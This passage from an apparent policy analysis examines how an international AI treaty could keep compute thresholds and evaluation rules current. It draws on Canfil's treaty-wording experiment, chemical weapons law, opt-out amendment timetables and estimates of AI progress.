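Opt-out amendment and a standing council both allow rules to change quickly. Another view is that the procedure matters less if the treaty is well drafted, because a good rule can cover technologies that nobody foresaw. A treaty can also let its limits change without an amendment, for example by setting a timetable in advance or adopting a standard that another body keeps current.

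### Vague and general wording

A precise rule makes clear what it covers, but new inventions can easily fall outside it. Canfil (2026) argues in *Convergent Flexibility* that wording can be loose in two ways and that only one of them helps with this problem.

General wording covers a wide category, but the limits of that category may still be fairly clear. A ban on "any AI model, however trained, that can copy itself onto other computers without permission" would cover models built with methods that do not exist yet. Vague wording, such as a ban on "dangerously powerful AI", would leave each government to decide what counts as dangerous.

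Canfil illustrates the difference with legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart's famous example of a ban on vehicles in a park. In 1885, a ban on horse-drawn carriages would have seemed sufficient. The first car appeared a year later, and its driver could have argued that the ban did not apply. A ban on vehicles would have covered the car without amendment.

Gaps in international law matter because states may generally do whatever no rule forbids. A general ban leaves fewer gaps than a specific one, but it can also be vague, which lets each side defend the reading it prefers. Most people would agree that a ban on vehicles covers cars, for example, but they might argue about skateboards.

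### An experiment with 450 legal professionals

Canfil tested this theory on 450 practising lawyers and advanced law students, recruited through five American law schools. They came from 62 countries, and 41 per cent said they had practised law. Each wrote a legal opinion for a contest with about $25,000 in prizes, and the median participant spent more than two hours writing.

The scenario was set in 2039, under an invented Orbital Convention that allowed each country 1,000 "restricted" satellites. One country had developed a new satellite called XNS, and the participants had to advise whether it was restricted. If it was, deploying it would put the country over its limit.

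Canfil varied three features of the case, each with two versions, and randomly assigned participants to one of the eight combinations. The treaty's wording was either precise or imprecise. For example, the precise text used the term "planetary barycenter", a planet-based centre of mass, while the imprecise text used "gravitational centerpoint". The satellite was either a small variation on earlier ones or a novel design whose path never exactly repeated and depended on the combined gravity of the Earth, Moon and Sun. The client was either a neutral registration authority or the government that had invented XNS and called it a top national priority.

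Participants also stated how confident they were, and Canfil combined the two answers into a seven-point scale. The precise treaty worked well for the familiar satellite, which participants readily classed as restricted. But they typically concluded that it permitted the novel satellite and that only a formal amendment could change this. Canfil estimates the effect of combining precise wording with novel technology at about 4.8 points. Participants who read the imprecise treaty leaned towards restriction for both satellites, though less firmly than those who read the precise treaty did for the familiar one.

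The client's interests made little difference to the conclusion. Advising the inventing government shifted opinions by about 0.3 points, which was not statistically significant. But the reasons changed, with advisers to the neutral authority relying more on the plain meaning of the text and advisers to the government giving more weight to its credibility and to how other states would react.

These results support general wording but do not isolate its effect, because the imprecise treaty contained two general clauses and two vague ones. Canfil mixed them to make the test harder, since earlier research had linked vagueness to evasion. Nobody read a treaty with only vague clauses, so the experiment cannot show how much worse vague wording would have done.

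Participants were also only giving advice, and a real government might go ahead against its lawyers' advice. Canfil accepts that some technologies may be too valuable for a state to give up. The invented convention had no withdrawal clause, so participants could not recommend leaving it.

### Tear gas and the Geneva Protocol

Canfil's historical case is the 1925 Geneva Protocol, which bans the use of chemical weapons in war. It is fewer than 350 words long and has no inspection rules. It covers "asphyxiating, poisonous or other gases" and all similar liquids, materials and devices. Tear gas hardly came up in the negotiations, and governments that joined kept using it for policing.

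In March 1965 news broke that American and South Vietnamese forces had used new, much stronger kinds of tear gas in combat. American officials replied that the gases were more humane than ordinary weapons because they were not designed to kill. But the Protocol makes no exception for non-lethal gases, and one of the new agents was known to kill at least 1 to 2 per cent of people exposed to it. President Lyndon Johnson responded to the criticism by requiring presidential approval for further use.

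The United States had helped draft the Protocol but had never ratified it. Richard Nixon's administration wanted to join to gain more influence over talks on a new chemical weapons treaty. In August 1969 an internal review found that most opinion probably favoured reading the Protocol as a ban on tear gas in war. Only two allies, Australia and Portugal, would openly support the opposite view. Nixon's successor, Gerald Ford, issued an executive order that largely renounced wartime use of tear gas, which cleared the way for ratification.

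The case shows that a short text can restrain a powerful state that had not foreseen how others would read it. However, the change took about a decade, and the Vietnam War was ending by then. Washington also wanted membership of the Protocol and a stronger position in the new talks in return. A leading AI state content to stay outside a treaty would not face the same pressure. Soldiers and reporters could also see tear gas being used, whereas a company can train an AI model out of sight.

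### The general-purpose criterion

Canfil cites the 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention as a treaty that failed this test. It runs to about 200 pages and lists chemicals in detail, but its lists omitted novichok, a group of nerve agents the Soviet Union had developed in secret. In March 2018, attackers used one of these agents against Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy, in Salisbury, England. Canfil argues that other states could not allege a violation because the agent was unlisted.

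The Chemical Weapons Convention's ban applies to toxic chemicals whether or not they are on its lists. Article II, as published by the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, counts all toxic chemicals as chemical weapons "except where intended for purposes not prohibited under this Convention". The exception applies only if the types and quantities fit the permitted purpose. Permitted purposes include industry, farming, medicine, research, protection against chemical weapons, and law enforcement. A toxic chemical is any chemical that can kill, temporarily incapacitate or permanently harm people or animals through its action on living processes.

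Lawyers call this rule the general-purpose criterion. OPCW's *What is a Chemical Weapon?* confirms that it applies to any chemical intended for use as a weapon, whether or not the treaty lists it. The Trench's *What is a chemical weapon?* gives the example of chlorine, an ordinary industrial chemical that becomes a weapon when somebody releases it to hurt people. The convention also settles the old argument about tear gas by allowing police to use it but banning it as a method of warfare.

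Ten days after the Salisbury attack, Britain told the OPCW's Executive Council that Russia had violated "the fundamental prohibition on the use of chemical weapons" (Wilson 2018, *Statement by H.E. Ambassador Peter Wilson*). The United States later certified that the attack put Russia in non-compliance with the convention, according to a government report reposted by Iran Watch. Russia denied involvement. Costanzi and Koblentz (2020) conclude in *Updating the CWC* that the treaty prohibited using novichok as a weapon even before the parties listed it.

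The parties added several novichok agents to the lists in 2020, which brought them under the treaty's declaration and inspection rules. Two months later somebody poisoned the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny with a related agent that the new entries did not cover. *Novichok Used in Russia, OPCW Finds* (Masterson, 2020) explains that the general-purpose criterion still prohibited its use.

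Canfil is therefore wrong about the legal gap, but the corrected case still supports the broader argument. The lists were bound to be incomplete, so the drafters needed a general clause, which allowed governments to condemn the use of a weapon the lists had missed. The Soviet Union hid its programme, and Western governments that knew about it kept quiet, partly to protect intelligence sources and partly to avoid publicising a new class of weapon. An AI company with a secret training method would put treaty drafters in a similar position.

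The purpose test itself would not transfer well to AI safety. A chemical company usually knows whether it is making a pesticide or a weapon, but an AI developer could create a dangerous model without meaning to. An AI treaty would need a rule that covered every training method but depended on what the model could do, whatever its developer intended.

The leading AI states may not want treaty wording that rarely needs amending. Canfil expects states confident of keeping a technological lead to prefer specific wording, because their rivals then have to negotiate an amendment to cover anything new.

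### Limits that tighten automatically

General wording works less well for a rule that needs a number, such as a compute threshold, but drafters can write future changes to the number into the original treaty. Suppose the parties to the invented 60-party treaty expect better algorithms to cut the computation needed for a given capability to a third every year. They set the threshold at 10²⁴ FLOP and specify in the treaty that it will be divided by three each year, which gives about 3.3 × 10²³ after one year, 1.1 × 10²³ after two and 3.7 × 10²² after three.

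If the forecast is right, the most capable model that developers are allowed to train stays about the same. The table shows what happens after three years if the forecast is wrong. Each figure is the amount of computation developers would have needed in the first year to match the most capable model they are allowed to train by then.

| Actual yearly improvement | Threshold fixed at 10²⁴ | Threshold divided by three each year |
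|---|---|---|
| Twofold | 8 × 10²⁴ | 3 × 10²³ |
| Threefold | 2.7 × 10²⁵ | 10²⁴ |
| Fivefold | 1.25 × 10²⁶ | 4.6 × 10²⁴ |

If algorithms improve fivefold a year, the falling threshold becomes almost five times too loose, compared with 125 times for a fixed one. If they improve only twofold, the falling threshold becomes more than three times stricter than the parties intended. Companies would then lose permission to train models that the treaty originally allowed, and their governments would probably demand an amendment. A single breakthrough that cut the computation needed sevenfold would also leave the limit seven times looser until someone amended it.

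A schedule has to change related rules as well. After a little over four years, this threshold would fall below 10²² FLOP, the level at which training runs start to need approval under the draft by Scher and colleagues. After ten years it would be so low that a single H100 chip could reach it in about five hours, and inspectors would have to watch individual chips. The parties would need a floor, an end date or a scheduled review.

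The treaty could instead use a formula that adjusts the threshold based on a measurement rather than a forecast. Each year a technical body would estimate how much computation it takes to match a reference model, and the threshold would change by the same proportion as the estimate. This would correct forecasting errors, but governments could still dispute the estimate, especially because the leading companies would hold most of the evidence about their own methods and have a reason to understate their progress.

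The main attraction of an automatic limit is that a cut goes ahead even if the parties are deadlocked. Under the invented treaty's three-quarters rule, 16 of the 60 parties can block a cut that needs an amendment. If the cut is already scheduled in the treaty, it happens unless 45 parties vote to change it. A reluctant party could not opt out either, because there would be no new amendment to object to. It would have to accept the cut or leave the treaty, so a government that expected its companies to suffer would probably fight the schedule during the original negotiations.

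### Outside standards

A treaty can also require parties to follow a standard that another organisation maintains. For example, it could oblige developers to test their models with the latest version of a named set of safety tests. When the organisation revised the tests, the duty would change too, without a vote by the parties.

If the treaty names the 2027 edition of a standard, parties know exactly what they have accepted, but the rule goes out of date like any other list. Referring to the current edition keeps the rule up to date, but governments give up control over its content.

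If the Additional Protocol on nuclear inspections had referred to the nuclear suppliers' current control list, the suppliers' ten additions since 1997 would have applied automatically. But states outside the suppliers' group would then have had to report on items that the group chose without them.

The doping convention offers a compromise. Its annex copies the sports world's prohibited list, but governments can object to each new version. An AI treaty could handle evaluation methods the same way. Compute thresholds are harder because they determine which products companies may build, and few governments would want them set by an outside body, perhaps one that AI companies helped to run.

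### A framework convention with later protocols

Villalobos and Maas recommend a framework convention, under which the parties can add rules in later protocols without amending the first treaty. They prefer this to a piecemeal approach, in which separate treaties each govern one issue and have no process for adding further rules.

They also warn that many framework conventions have been ineffective. States can join one, accept little of substance and never agree on the protocols. They therefore want the first treaty to include strong duties, and ways of implementing them, wherever states already agree. For AI, that might mean starting with incident reporting and common tests while negotiations over training limits continue.

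This structure suits large changes, such as the arrival of AI that does not need specialised chips, because the parties could write a new protocol without reopening the whole treaty. It is less suitable for adjusting a threshold every year, since states normally have to ratify each protocol. Frequent changes would still need a schedule, an outside standard or a quick amendment rule.

### Why inspectors still need numbers and lists

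The main objection to general wording is that inspectors cannot easily apply it. They would have to judge what somebody intends to do with a chemical, which is harder than checking whether it is on a list. Kelle (2022) points out in *Adding Novichok Nerve Agents to the CWC Annex on Chemicals* that even checking the lists can be hard for officials who are not chemists.

An AI inspector would have similar trouble. Computer records can help show whether a training run passed 10²⁴ FLOP, but finding out whether a model can copy itself without permission may take weeks of testing, and experts may disagree about the result. Companies also need to know whether a training run is legal before they pay for it, and they could not be sure of that under a ban based on abilities.

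Supporters of general wording can reply that a treaty can use both general wording and lists. In the Chemical Weapons Convention, the general-purpose criterion defines the ban, while the lists identify chemicals for verification. Kelle thinks no list will ever be complete but still considers the lists useful for verification. List entries can also be fairly general. One of the proposals that led to the 2020 additions described two families of chemicals with about 300 billion possible members, not counting some variations.

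An AI treaty could copy this arrangement. Its main text would ban models with certain abilities, however developers had trained them, and its annex would set the thresholds for registration and inspection. Suppose a company uses a new method to train a model with 9 × 10²³ FLOP, just under the threshold, and the model has a banned ability. The model would be legal if the threshold were the only rule, but under this treaty the government would have to stop its use, even though inspectors had no reason to examine the training run.

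A general ban would still apply if the treaty's annex were badly out of date, but the protection it offers depends on somebody discovering a breach. After the Salisbury attack, independent laboratories confirmed the chemical's identity from samples. A dangerous AI model might leave no such evidence while it stayed on a company's own computers, so other governments might learn of a breach only after the model had caused harm.

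## The case for explicit consent

Opt-out amendment, a standing council and general wording all allow a state's duties to grow without a new vote in its legislature. Defenders of explicit acceptance object to this when the change affects national security or a leading industry, and a lower compute threshold could affect both. They believe such a limit should bind a state only if its government accepts it, usually with the legislature's approval.

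Governments have defended explicit consent before. By 1985 the UN Secretariat had suggested that certain treaties could enter into force automatically, except for states that voted against them or sent an opting-out notice. States objected loudly, according to Helfer's *Nonconsensual International Lawmaking* (2007). Their objection was similar to the one against opt-out amendments, although the suggestion concerned whole treaties, a much larger step than amending an annex.

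### Changes that legislators never vote on

Under an opt-out rule, legislators vote once, when their country joins the treaty. If a parliament ratified the invented treaty with a threshold of 10²⁴ FLOP, its country's companies could have to stay below 10²³ a few years later, even though its legislators had never voted on the lower number.

The rule also changes who has to act. Under the US Constitution, two-thirds of the senators present must approve a treaty, so 34 of the 100 can stop one. A President who supports an opt-out amendment only has to wait for the objection period to end. Even a majority of senators could not, on their own, make the President send an objection.

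*The President, Congress, and Shared Authority Over International Accords* (Bradley, 2017), a law professor's testimony to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, described how American legislators have already lost much of their say over international agreements. Bradley reported that well over 90 per cent of the country's binding international agreements since the 1930s had bypassed the Senate's two-thirds vote. Most relied on authority that Congress had granted in advance. Presidents often used that authority years or decades later, and Congress did not review the resulting agreements.

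An opt-out clause creates much the same problem, although Bradley was not discussing annexes. The Senate would approve the procedure once, and later presidents would decide alone whether to accept each change.

Bradley's figures also show a weakness in the case for explicit consent. A treaty can require each government to accept an amendment explicitly, but it usually lets each country decide who has the power to accept. A president who claimed authority under an old statute might accept a lower threshold without asking Congress. Explicit acceptance therefore guarantees that the government makes a decision, but legislators are guaranteed a vote only where national law requires one.

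Supporters of opt-out amendment answer that legislators consented to later changes when they ratified the procedure. Helfer quotes the international lawyer Christian Tomuschat, who called such advance consent to majority amendments "a pure legal fiction" because nobody can know what the amendments will contain. The criticism applies most clearly to a council whose decisions bind every party. A party that can opt out has a second chance to refuse, provided its government notices the deadline and wants to opt out.

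### Whether consent improves compliance

The practical argument starts from the lack of a world police force, which means that most international rules depend on states' willingness to follow them. Helfer thinks ratification increases that willingness because leaders stake their reputations on the commitment and domestic institutions get to examine and endorse it.

Helfer calls a rule nonconsensual if it binds a state that has not actively accepted it, so opt-out amendments count. Helfer expects that a government that dislikes such a rule will most often fail to comply, though it could also try to renegotiate the rule, look for an escape or leave the treaty. A procedure that binds more states may therefore produce more violations.

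An individual opt-out reduces this danger because a government firmly opposed to an amendment can legally opt out of it. The 30 silent governments in the hypothetical treaty are the doubtful cases. The opt-out rule binds them to the lower threshold, but that will achieve little if they never write it into national law.

Helfer accepts that some rules can work without explicit consent. Less than three weeks after the attacks of 11 September 2001, the UN Security Council ordered all 191 member states to criminalise the financing of terrorism and freeze terrorist assets. It copied the core of this order from a treaty that only four states had ratified at the time. Helfer argues that such orders can work because fighting terrorism resembles what game theorists call an assurance game, in which each state prefers to cooperate as long as it expects the others to.

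Protecting the global environment is closer to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each state does better by breaking the rule whatever the others do. Compliance then depends on outside help, such as pressure from powerful states or benefits reserved for members.

Governments disagree about whether superintelligence would endanger even the country that built it or give the first country to build it a lasting advantage. A government that expected the danger would have good reason to respect a limit it had accepted by silence, but one that expected the advantage would have little reason to hold back just because it hadn't objected. Ratification might not be enough either, though a government that had argued for the limit in its own parliament would find it more embarrassing to break.

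Insisting on consent may also push decisions out of the treaty. *The Decay of Consent* (Krisch, 2014) examined competition law, climate change and terrorist financing, and found that international law in these areas still rested largely on consent, but that states increasingly bypassed that law in favour of informal and unilateral arrangements, which were often strongly hierarchical. If an AI treaty could not keep its limits current, the United States and China might set their own rules and press other countries to follow them. A small state would then have even less influence than under an opt-out rule.

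### The Montreal Protocol in an American court

American law adds the constitutional question of whether an international body can make rules that U.S. courts must enforce. The best-known case is *Natural Resources Defense Council v. Environmental Protection Agency* (*NRDC v. EPA*), which the D.C. Circuit decided in 2006.

It concerned methyl bromide, a pesticide that damages the ozone layer. In 1997 the parties to the Montreal Protocol adjusted the treaty so that developed countries had to stop producing and consuming the chemical by 2005, except for uses the parties agreed were critical. In March 2004 they approved 8,942 tonnes for critical uses in the United States in 2005. Up to 7,659 tonnes could come from new production or imports, and the rest had to come from existing stocks. The parties also said countries should take available stocks into account when authorising these uses.

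The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) authorised the full 7,659 tonnes, although the national stockpile seemed to be at least as large as the year's allocation. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, sued, arguing that the agency had broken the parties' decisions and therefore the Clean Air Act, which permits exemptions only to the extent consistent with the Protocol.

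The court ruled for the agency, holding that the decisions were not "law" under the Clean Air Act and that federal courts could not enforce them. The Protocol said only that the parties would agree on critical uses later, and the court treated their later decisions as political commitments that the parties would enforce through negotiation. The judges compared the Protocol to a hypothetical treaty with Germany and France to save fuel. If diplomats later agreed on a speed limit of 45 miles per hour, the judges reasoned, their agreement would not change American law.

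The judges left the larger constitutional question open by reading the statute in a way that avoided it. They wrote that treating the decisions as law would raise serious problems, because Congress would have either handed lawmaking power to an international body or allowed treaty amendments without the Senate's approval. Judge Edwards, in a separate opinion, called the holding "precise and limited".

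The court also did not rule on the Protocol's formal adjustments, which resemble an AI annex amendment more closely than the 2004 decision does. Both sides agreed that the disputed decisions were not adjustments, and Congress had already defined the Protocol to include any adjustments the parties adopted. In a comment on Opinio Juris' *NRDC v. EPA* (2006), John Knox noted that adjustments bind all parties under the Protocol. A court could hardly dismiss them as political commitments, so a dispute over one might force it to answer the constitutional question.

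The post itself, by Duncan Hollis, criticised the court for considering only two possibilities. Hollis, a lawyer for the American delegation at the 2003 and 2004 meetings, had never heard anyone there suggest that the decisions would have no legal force. A decision could bind the United States under international law even if no American court would enforce it. The Congressional Research Service's *International Law and Agreements* describes the same distinction for treaty provisions that do not take effect as domestic law on their own.

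An opt-out AI amendment could easily end up in this position. The lower threshold would bind the United States, but an American company could lawfully train models under the old one until Congress or a regulator acted. Legislators would still control what companies must do, but refusing to act would put the country in breach of the treaty.

Congress has limited such surprises by writing a cutoff date into law. After the 1997 adjustment, it told the EPA to phase out methyl bromide on a schedule no stricter than the Protocol's as it stood on 21 October 1998. Because the statute named that date, a later, tighter schedule would not have changed the EPA's instructions without a new law. An AI statute could fix its compute threshold in the same way, but American law would then differ from the treaty each time the annex changed.

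### Unanimous acceptance in the Council of Europe's convention

The Council of Europe's AI convention goes further than most defenders of explicit consent would ask, because an amendment enters into force only when every party has formally accepted it. A party, the Conference of the Parties or the Council's Committee of Ministers can propose an amendment, but the Committee of Ministers must approve it before the parties can accept it. If the proposal did not come from the conference, the committee hears the conference's opinion first. The Council of Europe's *Explanatory Report* (2024) says that requiring every party's acceptance is meant to give all parties an equal part in the decision and keep the convention uniform.

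This lets any party veto an amendment by doing nothing. The drafters nevertheless intended the procedure mainly for fairly minor technical and procedural changes, and expected major ones to go into amending protocols. If the invented treaty had the same rule, and each of its 60 governments again had a 30 per cent chance of completing its approval each year, the lower compute threshold would take about thirteen years to enter into force and would be badly out of date by then.

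The rule does less harm in the actual convention, which contains only broad principles. Hoxtell (2025), in *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation*, describes how domestic politics shaped that choice. Congress was still debating its approach to AI, so American negotiators favoured high-level principles and tried to confine the treaty to public uses of AI. The European Commission slowed the talks until the EU's member states gave it a formal mandate in November 2022. The convention exempts national security uses and most private-sector activity, so it leaves out much of what an AI safety treaty would need to regulate.

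Ratification has been slow even for this modest text. The European Union ratified the convention twenty months after it opened for signature. Because the Union is not a member of the Council of Europe, its ratification counts towards the five needed for entry into force but not towards the three that must come from members.

### Using the objection window in the legislature

Legislators can use the objection window to review amendments without having to vote on every one. The Chemical Weapons Convention offers an example. When the Senate approved the convention in April 1997, by 74 votes to 26, it attached 28 conditions, two of which deal with later changes.

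The U.S. Senate (1997) required the President to submit any amendment adopted by a full amendment conference as a new treaty, which needs a two-thirds vote. For additions to the chemical lists, it required only that the President inform and consult it. The President must notify the Foreign Relations Committee within 10 days after the convention's Director-General circulates a proposal. A report on the likely effects on American industry, national security and the country's inspection duties is due within 60 days of the circulation, or within 30 days of a favourable recommendation by the convention's Executive Council if that comes sooner. Before the Council acts, the President must also consult the Senate on whether the United States should object.

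These deadlines would fit an AI treaty with a six-month objection window. If the window opened with the depositary's notice, senators would have the report by day 60 and about four months left to hold hearings and press for an objection. With a 90-day window, they would have only one month. Shortening the window to keep up with AI would make this kind of review much harder.

The Senate's condition lets it give its views on additions to the lists but not block them, and it covers no other changes. In *Public Papers of the Presidents of the United States*, Clinton (1997) promised to implement the conditions but reserved the President's constitutional powers, including over diplomacy. Reporting duties can also fail. A 1972 law requires the executive branch to send Congress the international agreements it makes, yet in 2004 a House committee learned that the State Department had not sent more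 than 600 of them, as Bradley notes.

A legislature that wanted more control could order its government to object to any amendment the legislature had not approved by the deadline. Under the ozone model, the government could replace the objection with an acceptance once the legislature approved. This would give one country explicit consent without delaying the other parties or changing the treaty. It suits a small state with a cautious parliament. But if the United States adopted it, many of the world's frontier developers would stay under the old threshold until Congress acted. A government can also use the objection period to reject an amendment outright, as the United States did with recent changes to international health rules.

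The Senate might insist on a full vote for the most sensitive limits. In another of its 1997 conditions, it said it would consider agreements limiting American armaments in a "militarily significant manner" only as treaties. Senators who see frontier AI as a military asset could demand the same treatment for each cut in the compute threshold, while accepting reports and consultation for changes to evaluation methods.

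## Is a year too long for AI rules?

Careful review takes time, but a limit on AI training becomes less effective while the review goes on. Some existing opt-out procedures bind the parties about three months after a decision, while the ship safety convention's procedure takes at least eighteen months.

### Timetables in existing treaties

The table lists twelve instruments that can be amended if parties do not object, from fastest to slowest. Times in the last column run from adoption or formal notice, except in the chemical weapons row, where they run from the Executive Council's recommendation.

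| Instrument and article | Objection window | Further wait | Total in days |
|---|---|---|---|
| CITES, on trade in endangered species (Article XV) | 90 days | None | 90 |
| UNESCO anti-doping convention (Article 34) | 45 days | 45 days | 90 |
| Chicago Convention, on civil aviation (Article 90) | 3 months or longer | None required | 91 or more |
| Ozone convention (Article 10) | 6 months | None | 183 |
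| Basel Convention, on hazardous waste (Article 18) | 6 months | None | 183 |
| Desertification convention (Article 31) | 6 months | None | 183 |
| Chemical Weapons Convention (Article XV) | 90 days | 180 days | 270 |
| Plastic explosives convention (Article VII) | 90 days | 180 days | 270 |
| Stockholm Convention, on long-lasting pollutants (Article 22) | 1 year | None | 365 |
| International Health Regulations (Article 59) | 10 months | 2 months | 365 |
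| Ship pollution convention, MARPOL (Article 16) | 10 months or longer | 6 months | 487 or more |
| Ship safety convention (Article VIII) | 2 years, or as little as 1 if the adopting body agrees | 6 months | 548 to 913 |

Four of the twelve take a year or more, so a long wait is common, but the opt-out method doesn't require it. Negotiators choose the waiting periods and how soon a change binds a party that drops its objection. Under the ozone clause published by UNEP, an objector that later accepts a change is bound at once. Under the desertification treaty's equivalent, UNCCD's *Article 31. Adoption and Amendment of Annexes*, an objector is bound on the ninetieth day after it withdraws its objection.

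Some of the slower treaties regulate things that take a long time to rebuild, such as ships. A shipyard may have to redesign a hull to meet a new rule, while a customs office can start refusing permits for a newly listed parrot within weeks. The time needed to comply with AI rules also varies. A developer can cancel a planned training run in a day, but manufacturing and installing a new monitoring device takes longer.

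The totals also leave out the time before the vote. The ozone, Basel, Stockholm and desertification treaties require the secretariat to circulate a proposal at least six months before the meeting that decides on it. The two shipping conventions also require six months, and CITES requires 150 days. A six-month ozone procedure therefore takes at least a year from proposal to binding rule, and a ship safety amendment takes at least two years. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows up to 150 days of review before its objection window opens, which brings its total to 420 days. With this earlier time included, nine of the twelve can take about a year or longer.

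Even these figures exclude the time needed to write the proposal. After the Salisbury attack, for example, the parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention took more than two years to list novichok agents. The anti-doping convention's process takes only 90 days because a specialist agency drafts each year's list before governments receive it.

### How quickly AI is changing

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, measures progress by the length of the tasks models can complete. It sets those lengths by paying skilled professionals to do software, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks and timing them. A model's 50 per cent time horizon is the task length at which METR predicts the model will succeed half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* stresses that the time horizon measures difficulty, and that models usually finish such tasks several times faster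 than people do.

In January, METR (2026) estimated the doubling time of these horizons at about 131 days for models released since 2023. At that pace, the horizon grows 1.6-fold during a 90-day procedure and about ninefold during a 420-day procedure. The growth rate seems more reliable than the horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, with more realistic uncertainty about how long people take. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way.

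METR's tests show how quickly an evaluation method can become outdated. METR released a larger set of tasks on 29 January 2026. On 8 May, 99 days later, it added a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with that set. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published an update 196 days after that, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. The update added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). If a treaty had put the January tasks in an annex under a one-year procedure, they would have stopped giving reliable measurements of the strongest models before any party had to use them.

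According to Newsroom America, METR also asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the evaluations useful. People still have to write the tests, so a treaty body could not keep its evaluation annex current by leaving the drafting to AI.

AI development may be speeding up. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that the company, which makes the Claude models, was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR staff spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data for the assessment. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR would not be surprised by a figure as low as 1.3 or as high as 3, and that it guesses AI's own contribution to research accounts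 for about 80 per cent of the acceleration. Scores on Anthropic's internal capability index were rising 1.9 times as fast as before, but the figure fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers.

Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. A treaty's technical body would face the same obstacle if it had to prove to 60 governments that a threshold had become too loose.

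Cotra (2026), who works at METR but was not involved in the assessment, goes further in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, arguing that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. Most of the treaties in the table need about that long for a single amendment. The extrapolation assumes that nobody intervenes, but the purpose of a strict AI treaty would be to slow such progress.

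The Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research institute Epoch AI compiles from many benchmarks, also shows fast progress. Claude Fable 5.2 scored a record 174 on its release on 9 November 2026. The previous high was 169, set by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, note that the new score is above the trend for earlier reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, but is just one data point.

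An earlier analysis, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), found that progress had sped up on three of four measures, with reasoning models improving two to three times as fast as other models. Those three measures mostly cover programming and mathematics, where computers can check the answers and companies can easily train models to do better. The fourth measure, which allowed models only five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration, though it had less data. Tests of coding ability will therefore probably need replacing sooner than tests of judgement.

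### How far a threshold loosens during the wait

None of these measures translates directly into a compute threshold. The useful number for a threshold is how fast the computation needed for a given capability falls. If it falls by a factor of *r* each year, a fixed threshold is looser by a factor of *r* raised to the power *d*/365 after *d* days. At threefold a year, it is 1.3 times looser after 90 days, 3.5 times after 420 days and 6 times after 600 days.

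According to MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), the threefold figure comes from a 2024 paper whose data end in 2023 and mainly cover pre-training, the first stage of training. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), Anson Ho counts all stages of training and guesses that the computation needed falls about tenfold a year, with an 80 per cent chance that the true figure is between twofold and fiftyfold.

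The table shows how many times looser a fixed threshold becomes at each rate. Ninety days matches CITES and the anti-doping convention, and 600 days is close to the ship safety minimum plus some weeks for paperwork.

| Delay | Twofold a year | Threefold (older estimate) | Tenfold (Ho's best guess) | Fiftyfold a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 days | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.8 | 2.6 |
| 6 months | 1.4 | 1.7 | 3.2 | 7.1 |
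| 420 days | 2.2 | 3.5 | 14 | 90 |
| 600 days | 3.1 | 6 | 44 | 620 |

If methods improved tenfold a year, the 420-day procedure in the invented 60-party treaty would be too slow for a tenfold cut in the threshold to work. Methods would improve fourteenfold before the cut took effect, so the new threshold would allow a more capable model than the old one did when the cut was proposed.

A compute threshold can also go out of date before a treaty exists. Scher and colleagues expected models trained at their ban level, 10²⁴ FLOP, to be more capable, potentially much more, by the time any agreement took effect. If training efficiency improves tenfold a year, 10²⁴ FLOP now achieves what took 10²⁵ FLOP when they wrote their draft a year ago. That larger figure is more than twice the computation used to train DeepSeek-R1.

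### How much to trust the tenfold rate

Ho calls the evidence "pretty shoddy". Companies rarely disclose how much computation they use, and benchmarks stop being informative too soon to show long trends. Published estimates for pre-training run from 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year, including error margins. One method picks a capability level and tracks the least computation anyone has needed to reach it, but often only a handful of models determine the trend. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) used a direct method of this kind, which it described as quite unreliable, and got results from twofold to 400-fold, with a median of about tenfold. MIRI used a similar approach on models from 2023 to 2025 and got 16-fold to 60-fold, depending on how it combined the capability levels.

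Ho still thinks "several times per year" is reasonable, partly because different methods give similar estimates. A comparison of two models also supports it without relying on a long trend. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b used about as much training computation as GPT-3 but does much better on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, which implies a two- to fivefold improvement a year.

A treaty that stopped developers from scaling up might also slow the algorithmic progress its rules have to keep up with. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) presents evidence that much of the measured progress came from using more computation, because some methods help large models far more than small ones. In its experiments, switching from an older design to a modern transformer reduced the computation needed by a factor of 6.3 at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 at 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP. Two such innovations could account for most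 of the progress between 2017 and 2023.

Drafters should not rely on this. The experiments went no higher than 10¹⁸ FLOP, so applying their results to runs of 10²³ means extrapolating across five orders of magnitude. They also did not cover better training data, which Ho considers a major source of progress. One way to get better data is distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97 per cent of its teacher's performance with 3 per cent of the computation. Many models far above the proposed limit already exist, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) estimates that the largest training runs have probably passed 10²⁶ FLOP. Developers could use those models as teachers while keeping their own training runs under the limit.

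The acceleration at Anthropic points the other way. Ho's guess is from February, nine months before METR published its assessment. If efficiency gains were now coming twice as fast, tenfold a year would become a hundredfold, and even a 90-day delay would loosen a threshold about threefold. This is only a rough upper estimate, because METR did not measure efficiency gains directly, but it is a reason not to plan around the older threefold figure.

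### Allowing for the delay in advance

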